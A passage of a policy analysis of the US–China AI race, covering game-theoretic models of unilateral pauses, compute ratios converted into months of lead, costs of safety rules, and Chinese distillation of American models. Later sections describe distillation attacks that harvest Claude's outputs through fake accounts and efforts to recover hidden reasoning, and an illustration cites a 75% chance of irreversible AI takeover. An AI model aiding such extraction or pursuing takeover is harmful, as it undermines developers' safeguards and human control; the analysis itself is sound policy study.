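|---|---|---|
| Preemption | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
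| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

A clear lead makes it much easier to pause alone. If an evenly matched state pauses while its rival races, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, so it pauses only if losing control would be almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good. A clear leader's chance falls from 88% to 62%, and it will pause if losing control would be 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good.

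But the same lead makes the laggard less willing to join a pause. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. Racing adds less than 6 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because the danger arises only if the laggard wins. An evenly matched state that raced against a paused rival would gain slightly more, 32 percentage points, but would add over 12 points of catastrophe risk, so it would gain less relative to the risk it added.

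The thresholds also depend on the other two parameters, the winner's advantage and the uncertainty. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the clear leader will pause alone at a cost of about 0.6, and the laggard will match it at 2.2. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" is assuming the maximum winner's advantage, which makes restraint hardest to justify.

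In a September column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha used the preprint to criticise Amodei. He called *We Must Pace the Frontier* "a Subversion document" because it assumes that China will not stop and relies on export controls to keep China from catching up. He wrote that Subversion ends in the model when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, "not when its chip supply falls".

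The formulas support Sinha on the laggard's motives. Fewer chips widen the gap, and the wider the gap, the more harmful a catastrophe must be before the laggard will pause. But the formulas also show why export controls might be worth having. The laggard still sprints when the clear leader's gap doubles, but its chance of winning the sprint falls from 38% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from about 6% to 1%. Sinha does not mention that a smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty could also end Subversion.

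He is wrong to describe the 15% as the median of a survey. Roussel and colleagues chose it themselves after looking at several. In one, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. The choice is defensible, but the results depend on it. A smaller risk also means a smaller gain in speed from racing, because the formulas calculate both from the same safety level. At a 10% risk, the clear leader would pause alone at a cost of about 0.8 instead of 1.4, while the laggard would not pause until the cost reached about 4.6 instead of 3.6.

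A bigger weakness is the preprint's definition of a pause. In its model, a state that pauses takes a fixed handicap and can still win the race, and someone may win even if both states pause. That describes careful development better than a halt, whose handicap would grow with every month it lasted.

The preprint's hopeful conclusion, that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people think, also rests on signs that fear of losing control is growing. Most of these signs are open letters, American polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. They provide little evidence of how the Chinese government sees the danger, which matters because in a race with a clear leader, the laggard's view determines whether the outcome is Subversion or Safe Harmony.

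*Pause from Behind*, another LessWrong post, questions whether the laggard should race at all. If the leader's AI might kill everyone, and the leader is hurrying because it fears being overtaken, the laggard may do best to stop first and prove that it has stopped. Under certain conditions, the leader's best response is to pause too. China could in principle pause first, but a government that suspects American talk of safety is a form of containment is unlikely to do so.

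### What changes when each side can respond?

In the models discussed so far, each side chooses only once, but real governments can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. They suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

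What happens depends on how dangerous racing is, compared with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)
upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival improves. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, neither firm will stick to a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping to a safe pace can both be stable, as in an assurance game. Above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

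Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, just below the upper cutoff. The leader starts slightly ahead and slows to the pace of safety research while the follower catches up. If the follower then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once. So when the danger is high, restraint can leave the leader only slightly worse off even if the follower never slows down.

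Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, which supports Amodei's claim that a slowdown is more worthwhile now that researchers can use the time well. Another result is that if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader does better to keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the existing AI models would be dangerous in the meantime. A country that plans to slow down should therefore do so before capabilities get that far ahead.

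In *Racing to the Precipice*, where both sides choose once, knowing a rival's position can tempt a leader to cut corners. Here that knowledge helps deter cheating, because firms can respond to each other. A firm that hides its progress can race until its rival notices, and the longer that takes, the larger the lead it can build. Between the two cutoffs, firms therefore keep pacing only if they discover each other's progress quickly enough. The US–China rivalry is much closer to this model than to a one-time choice, and the finding favours embedded evaluators, who would see models before their release.

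A leader's restraint may slow its rivals even without a threat. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for them, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. According to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), where two of the three authors work, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more carefully should lead the others to slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and coauthors also warn that limits on compute don't always help. With few competitors, firms with more resources may spend more of them on safety, and a cap would remove that extra spending.

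In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within a middle range.

### A break-even calculation

None of these models gives a simple test for a leader whose rival will race regardless, but the following example, with invented numbers, does. For the leading country, leading safely is worth 1, its rival leading safely is worth 0.4, and catastrophe is worth 0. The risk of catastrophe is 30% if the leader races, 10% if it restrains itself and stays ahead, and 30% if the rival takes the lead. The example assumes that a leader that races is certain to stay ahead, and that one that restrains itself stays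 ahead with probability p.

value of racing = 0.7 × 1 = 0.70
value of restraint = p × 0.9 × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 + 0.62p

Restraint pays if 0.28 + 0.62p is greater than 0.70, which means that p must exceed about 68%. In other words, the leader can accept up to a 32% chance of being overtaken. Changing one assumption at a time gives these thresholds:

| Change | Chance of keeping the lead at which restraint breaks even |
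|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Restraint lowers the leader's risk only to 20% | 81% |
| Restraint removes the leader's risk | 58% |
| Racing carries a 15% risk | 92% |
| Racing carries a 50% risk | 35% |
| The rival's risk is 10% | 63% |
| The rival's risk is 50% | 71% |
| A safe rival lead is worth 0.8 | 41% |
| A safe rival lead is worth 0 | 78% |
| Catastrophe is worth −5 | 26% |

How much safer the leader becomes by slowing down matters most among the risks. If restraint left the risk at 30%, the leader would do as well by slowing down as by racing only if it were certain to stay ahead.

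The rival's carelessness makes little difference unless catastrophe is much worse than coming second. Raising the rival's risk from 10% to 50% moves the threshold by only eight points, because the leader has already lost more than half of what it values once the rival is in front. If catastrophe is valued at −5, restraint is always the better choice when the rival's risk is 10%, but at 50% the leader needs a 56% chance of staying ahead to justify it. People who fear extinction therefore have the strongest reason both to slow down and to care who might overtake them.

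The calculation favors racing because it assumes that a leader who races will certainly stay ahead, which no leader can be sure of. If racing kept the lead only 95% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 64%. Whether a real leader could reach that threshold depends on how many months ahead it is and how many months it would lose under the rule.

### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured most of the numbers that go into these models. Two governments could accept the same formula but reach opposite policies because their estimates of how harmful losing control would be differ by a factor of ten.

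The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president faces an election every four years and may choose policies that bring benefits before the next one. Companies within each country also race one another. A government might prefer a joint pause but be unable to impose it at home.

Most rules under discussion are milder than a pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option, continuing with more safety work, could be rational in some specific circumstances, but they did not model it. In their model, the race also ends when one state builds superintelligence. In reality, the state that is behind could go on to build its own, with its own chance of disaster.

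In *Racing to the Precipice*, the Leuven preprint and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the laggard's capability does not depend on the leader's work. For the question of regulating alone, this is probably the most serious gap in the models. Chinese developers can read American research and train their AI systems on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. If much of their progress comes from American work, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the leader's chance of staying ahead would be higher than the arms-race models imply.

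## How much of a lead would different rules cost?

In the break-even example, restraint made sense for the leading country if it had at least a 68% chance of staying ahead. To estimate the real chance, a government needs to know how long its lead is and how much a rule would shorten it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The effect of a rule on the lead is harder to measure, because no country has yet capped its own AI compute. But most of the stricter rules take compute away from research, and researchers have estimated how much time a given amount of compute is worth.

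### How much more compute does the United States have?

Published ratios of American to Chinese AI compute run from about 3 to 1 up to 50 to 1, mostly because they count different things. The Institute for Progress (IFP) compares the leading laboratories on each side, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Scott Alexander's 2025 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, compares whole countries, as do AI Futures Project's defence of one of its forecasts and a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts chips. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China’s AI runs on American chips* also gives a figure for each country's chip production.

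| Estimate | US to China | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 50 to 1 | AI compute that each country makes |
| IFP, in ChinaTalk | 16 to 1 | AI compute that the top laboratories can use, including chips that Chinese ones rent abroad |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 to 1 | Total FLOP available to each country |
| Federal Reserve, in Just Security | 5 to 1 (74% and 14% of the world total) | High-end AI compute, 2025 |
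| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 (75% and 15% of the world total) | Advanced chips suitable for AI, 2024 |
| CSIS | 3 to 1 (14.3 million and 4.6 million) | Number of AI chips, projected for the end of 2025 |

The CSIS ratio is low partly because CSIS counts all chips equally. Most of the chips in the Chinese total are weaker versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the rest are Huawei's, so the American advantage in computing power is larger than 3 to 1. But CSIS also leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which would add to the Chinese side. The 50-to-1 figure is too high because it covers only what each country makes, and China gets much of its compute from American chips.

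The ratio also changes from year to year. Alexander cites an IFP projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

Rules that bind frontier companies would take compute from their laboratories, not from the whole country, so the most useful comparison is between laboratories. But a government can quickly change the ratio between two laboratories by pooling chips. AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its forecast, China gathers 10% of the world total into a single project while the leading American company has 15–20%, an American advantage of at most 2 to 1. CSIS likewise argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips. It thinks China could probably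 already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, but doubts that China could keep up once a single model needs millions of chips.

### From compute to months

IFP estimates that a 16-to-1 advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. Sixteen is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. By the same reasoning, a leader that halves its compute loses 3.25 months:

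months lost = 3.25 × log₂(compute before ÷ compute after)

Because the relationship is logarithmic, each halving of a company's compute sets it back by the same 3.25 months, even though the second halving removes only half as many chips as the first. ChinaTalk therefore argues that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and fall behind by less than people expect.

The table applies the formula to cuts of different sizes. The last three columns show what would remain of the American advantage, depending on which count is right.

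| Compute left | Time lost | If the ratio is 16 to 1 now | If it is 10 to 1 | If it is 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3 days | 15.7 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 2 weeks | 14.4 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 6 weeks | 12 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3.25 months | 8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 6.5 months | 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 10.8 months | 1.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

A 2% cost is trivial under any of these estimates. Cutting American laboratories' compute to one tenth would leave them with slightly more than China if IFP is right, the same amount if Alexander is right, and half as much if the ratio of American to Chinese compute is now 5 to 1.

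The figure of 3.25 months per halving is uncertain. Alexander thinks a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per halving. At the upper end, every loss in the table more than doubles, but the lead from compute grows by the same factor, so each rule uses up the same share of it.

Research on algorithms offers another check on the 3.25-month doubling time, which is equivalent to a 13-fold increase each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software lets developers reach the same capability with about six times less training compute each year. Hardware growth would have to supply the remaining factor of about two. If hardware grows faster than that, the frontier moves faster and each halving of compute takes less than 3.25 months off the lead. With a fourfold increase in hardware each year, for example, a halving would take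 off about 2.6 months.

Software may improve even faster for developers who are catching up. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, and the discussion of it give estimates from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, though some participants think the higher figures are too high. These rates matter less for a leader, which has no one ahead of it to learn from.

IFP's estimate of 13 months is also almost twice the gap that Epoch measures. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks lets China recover about half of the lead. But with a 5-to-1 ratio, the same formula gives a lead of 7.5 months, which is close to the measured gap and leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. An error in the ratio would therefore distort the estimates of both how much of the lead a rule would give up and how much China depends on American models.

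### Testing and disclosure

Alexander uses his ratio to argue that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add far too little cost to affect the race. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a company such as OpenAI would spend $25 million to do similar work itself. He guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost.

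People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay rather than money, and they suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for what he expected safety advocates to ask for next, mainly outside audits and chips that report their location. Together that makes 1–2%, or at most about three days of progress.

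The 1% is an informal guess from a few unnamed employees, but it is believable for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both let a company keep training while it writes its reports. It would not hold for a law that makes companies wait for a regulator's approval, because extra spending can't make up for the lost time the way it can cover more testing. If a review held up each training run by a month, the delay alone would set companies back ten times as much as Alexander's 2%. The plan Amodei published in November 2026 includes such approvals, since regulators could block a training run.

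Alexander also considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that legislators might pass ten such laws. If each law added 10% to the cost of a training run, the same money would buy only 39% as much compute, and companies would lose about four and a half months. He accepts that this might decide a close race.

Some safety rules may lengthen the lead instead. SB 53 requires large developers to say how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a rival that stole one could immediately gain months of progress. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. Alexander concludes that it is too early to know whether such rules slow America down relative to China or speed it up. His point about the direction of the effect is reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how many thefts or smuggled chips the rules would prevent.

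### Delays

If a delay covers only public release, the company can continue its research and improve its internal models as fast as before. The main cost is lost revenue. ChinaTalk does not count such a delay as pacing and expects it to preserve the American lead, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to learn from.

Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is different because it limits what a company's own researchers can use. How much it slows the company depends on how much each new model helps to build the next. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months. If its researchers get no real help from the newest one, the wait doesn't slow them. But if they can't begin the next model without it, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle from six months to nine, and the company makes only eight months of progress in a year.

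Companies now fall somewhere between these extremes. An August 2026 report from IFP notes that each recent generation of models has taken over more of the research tasks that people used to do, so the same delay will use up more of a lead. AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage of its own nine-month wait. The rule would reduce a lead only a little if AI did not speed up research much, and would reduce it most during a rapid takeoff, when the group thinks slowing down is most valuable.

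### Rules on how people use AI

The compute formula doesn't cover rules for schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. Alexander thinks these could do more harm to America's position than anything aimed at frontier developers. His example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024. As he describes it, any institution that used AI to make decisions would have to assess every year whether its systems discriminated, tell the people affected, and let them appeal.

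A trillion-dollar developer can absorb a fixed cost for each training run, but a small business might decide that AI isn't worth the legal trouble. Alexander believes China accepts being one or two years behind on models for now and hopes to win by using its weaker models more widely, in factories, drones and public services. If so, a rule that discourages thousands of American users from using AI helps China more than one that takes 1% from OpenAI.

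He admits that none of this is easy to measure in compute costs, and he bases his description of Chinese strategy mostly on personal conversations. The argument applies best to economic and military strength, which depend on how widely a country uses AI. It applies less to hacking, where a country may need only one company with the best model.

Caps on research also have a benefit that opponents usually leave out, which is that a company can use the chips it may not use for research to serve more customers. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon doesn't expect to have enough computing power to meet customer demand this year or next, so the chips would probably not sit idle. IFP's version of pacing would also put some of the freed compute into wider use of existing AI.

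### The 5% research ration

AI Futures Project's allocation proposal would leave companies at most 5% of their compute for capability research, a much stricter limit than any rule whose effect Alexander estimated. How much of their lead companies would lose depends on what share of their compute they use for research now.

The leading companies do not routinely publish the share of their compute that goes to research. AI Futures Project lists compute allocation among the facts that companies could begin to disclose. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites Epoch data showing that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $18 billion on compute for research and development since 2024. Calculating research's share would also require a matching figure for inference. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American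 companies spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Taken literally, this puts research above 50%, but the figure may cover only the compute used for training.

The table therefore shows how much of the lead would be lost at three possible shares. The last column uses the group's assumption that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute.

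| Share spent on capability research now | Cut to 5% | Cut to 5%, with help from safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 50% | 10.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 70% | 12.4 months | 9.1 months |

Most of these figures exceed the seven-month gap that Epoch measures. If China kept its old speed and the rule stayed in force long enough, the United States would probably fall behind. The arms-race argument is a fair objection to this proposal.

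The result is more favourable when only compute is counted. This assumes that laboratories in both countries now spend half their compute on research. With a 16-to-1 advantage, American laboratories would still have 1.6 times as much research compute as Chinese ones, or 3.2 times as much with the help from safety research. With a 5-to-1 advantage, they would have half as much, or the same amount with that help.

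AI Futures Project does not want to keep the ration if it puts China ahead. It estimates the raw U.S. lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. The United States could slow its companies for part of that year and then let them speed up again. The group would also start with a safety share of about 5% rather than the full 25%, and raise it only if the published research helped safety much more than capabilities.

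The plan to speed up again in time depends on knowing how far China has got. CSIS expects Beijing to conceal major breakthroughs, so the United States might learn of them only one or two years later. If that is right, it could lose its whole lead before noticing. Chinese companies have so far tended to release models quickly, which makes their progress easier to follow, but the Chinese government might stop these releases if it thought China was about to overtake the United States.

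### Caps that last, and full pauses

A cut in compute shrinks the leader's lead gradually. The leader keeps the models it has already trained, and even if it stopped all research, its lead over a rival that kept its old speed would shrink by only a month for each month that passed. The leader would therefore lose at most about six months of its lead in a six-month pause. Under a ration that would eventually shrink the lead by 10.8 months, it would lose less than that if Congress repealed the ration after half a year. When Anthropic put off a training run by at least six weeks, it risked about six weeks of its lead.

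A permanent rule can set a company back further each year, depending on how legislators write it. If a law limits research to a share of each company's compute, research can still grow as the company buys more chips. The company then ends up a fixed distance behind where it would have been, as long as its algorithms improve at the same rate as before.

Under a ceiling fixed in FLOP, the loss has no such limit. The rival's training runs keep growing while the leader's stay the same size, so the leader can improve its models only through better algorithms. If algorithms provide a sixfold gain each year out of a total 13-fold gain, the leader advances at about 70% of its old speed and loses about 3.6 months of its lead every year. A seven-month lead would be gone by the end of the second year.

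Both calculations probably overestimate how fast algorithms would improve under a cap. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, and AI Futures Project argues that a shortage of compute already limits how fast they find improvements. Under either kind of cap, they would run fewer experiments, so the loss would grow faster. However, capped companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers, and could recover some of the lost time by switching those chips to research once the cap ended.

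The length of the lead also depends on how one measures it. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the usual figure is backward-looking, giving the time since the frontier was where the trailing side is today. Epoch's seven months is one such figure. A country considering a pause needs to know instead how long its rival will take to reach the present frontier. The two measures are equal only if the rival advances at the leader's old speed. AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is forward-looking, which is one reason it is longer than the four to eight months the group gives for the raw lead.

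### When AI does the research

All these conversions assume that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. That pace might change abruptly if AI could do AI research by itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after such systems existed, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. AI could then repeatedly improve itself through software alone, without new chip factories.

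Compute would still limit automated AI research. AI Futures Project modelled a company whose pool of research talent grew a thousandfold, with every automated researcher as good as the best people in the field. Progress became only 25 times faster, because the researchers had to share the same chips for their experiments. Even at that speed, a one-month lead would be worth about two years of progress at today's rate. A ration that used up the last few months of a country's lead just before this speedup could do far more damage than the same ration years earlier.

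Independent data show little sign of such a jump so far. IFP reported in August 2026 that Epoch's measurements showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend. In simulations, Epoch could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. A government could use this signal to decide when the old conversion no longer holds, but two to three months is a large part of a seven-month lead.

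AI Futures Project would begin strict limits at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The group acknowledges that its own ration, a fixed percentage, gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The time would be more useful later, when the risks are greater and better models could help with safety research.

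The group's preferred alternative in July was to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum that the United States could meet without falling behind China. In the group's illustration, a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. The limit lowers that chance to about 40%, which is the danger that remains after the United States has given up as much of its lead as it safely can. This rule would not shorten the American lead by a fixed number of months, because officials would loosen it whenever China came too close.

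The group wanted more by December, when Lifland (2026), responding to Amodei's November essay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. Lifland argued that if China refused a deal and was determined to race, American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is far longer than any of the estimates of the American lead, including Alexander's one to two years.

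## Would rivals keep advancing if the leader slowed down?

China's AI progress might slow if America's did. Estimates of how much of its lead the United States would lose under a rule usually assume that China's speed would not change, which is the second premise of the arms-race argument. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so they would have less to learn if those models improved more slowly. The Chinese government might also restrain its own companies, because it fears the same dangers or because the United States has gone first.

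### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI's average gap of seven months comes from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 with a score of 144.6, which OpenAI's o3 had passed about seven and a half months earlier, in April. But the index gives DeepSeek's score a range of 141 to 147, which American developers took several months to cross, so the gap for any single model is quite uncertain.

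Measurements from the middle of 2026 suggested that China was catching up. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The study covered only hacking tasks, though NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents the result as general. In September, Mozilla put the gap between the best open and closed models at 4.4 months, judging by the length of task they can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

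The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that a US government study in May found a similar gap. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese companies "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

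The smallest figure given for the American lead, 2.7%, measures a difference in user ratings rather than time. The Stanford AI Index takes it from Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two models' answers. War on the Rocks cites the figure's fall from 17% in 2023 as evidence that American leadership has weakened. But two models can seem almost equal to users asking ordinary questions and still differ greatly on work that takes a day.

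Later in the autumn, the gap seemed to widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months. The best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American model scored 65, though the firm had recently changed its tests.

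Nearly all these figures are based on release dates, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average because American companies often keep their best models to themselves at first, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. In June, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.ai's cofounder Tang Jie predicted that China would match it before the end of the year. A Chinese match in December would be six months behind counting from Mythos's release, but ten months behind counting from February. Tang has also warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because of unreleased American models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

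### How a follower gains from the leader's work

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and faces less wind resistance. Distillation is the best documented of the several ways these developers benefit from following.

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and, where possible, the written reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to reproduce them. American companies teach their models many of the skills behind those answers through reinforcement learning, and a follower that has the answers can skip much of the trial and error. Hindustan Times describes a study in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

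Distillation needs surprisingly little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 requires about 4 billion tokens, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But a distilled model performs worse than the original, especially if it is small. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

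The follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning. Drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that the copied data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come later, when the model practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefits of distillation are very uneven, and largest for companies that lack their own training methods for a skill.

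Developers can also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Knowing that something works also helps a follower decide where to put its effort. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars now if ChatGPT had not launched.

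Waiting also makes data cheaper. American companies pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later. In ChinaTalk's example, a company that waits until the price has fallen by 90% gets the same training and can spend the savings elsewhere. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* concludes that being months behind may reflect late access more than worse research.

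Finally, a rival can steal a finished model or the secrets behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. If so, racing to build superhuman AI could give China the same AI almost immediately, and a country that slowed down while it improved its security might end up with a longer lead.

American chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad also help them, no matter how fast American models improve. The other kinds of help would shrink if the leader slowed down, because it would produce fewer new models to query, fewer methods to imitate and less worth stealing.

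### What American companies say they have caught

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Fortune (2026) reported. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software by itself. OpenAI and Google disclosed similar activity. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all considered this a breach of their terms of service.

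Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic told senators Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months, and more than 180 million to five Chinese companies over five months.

These counts measure messages, not what the Chinese models learned, and they come from a competitor of the accused companies. But some of the evidence comes from China. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distil leading models, including without permission. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

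The White House took up the accusation in an April memo. Daily Maverick's *The elephant in the room* (2026) notes that the White House concedes in the memo that distilled models do not match the originals, and that American companies also distil one another's models. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai reads the memo as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI and competition around it in line with American interests.

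In October Anthropic claimed that new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company blocks reasoning from moving between accounts, runs a classifier that looks for extraction attempts, and bans or limits repeat offenders. It also charges for requests it refuses. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

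The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as counting "reasoning tokens", so the company's figure does not cover ordinary answers. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, where some sellers also offer their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and training on these reconstructions greatly improved other models.

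Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. A customer needs to see which files Claude edits and which tests it runs, and a Chinese company can train on those actions without seeing its reasoning. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

### How much is fast-following worth?

IFP made the most detailed estimate of how much distillation helps rivals catch up. It expects compute alone to give a 13-month lead, and it used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months. At 3.25 months for each doubling of compute, 6.5 months equals two doublings, so 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

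Other estimates are close to this one:

- ChinaTalk adds IFP's 6.5 months to a measured gap of six to seven, so China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It suspects that the true figure is somewhat higher, because IFP counted only distillation.
- Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.
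- AI Futures Project's guess that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, set against a raw lead of four to eight months, implies that China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of its present speed. The group does not show how it reached the figure.

The agreement is not independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk's number includes IFP's. ChinaTalk's correction for unreleased models also creates a problem that it leaves unresolved. If the true gap is nine months and compute alone would produce a gap of 13, then all the channels together shorten it by only four months.

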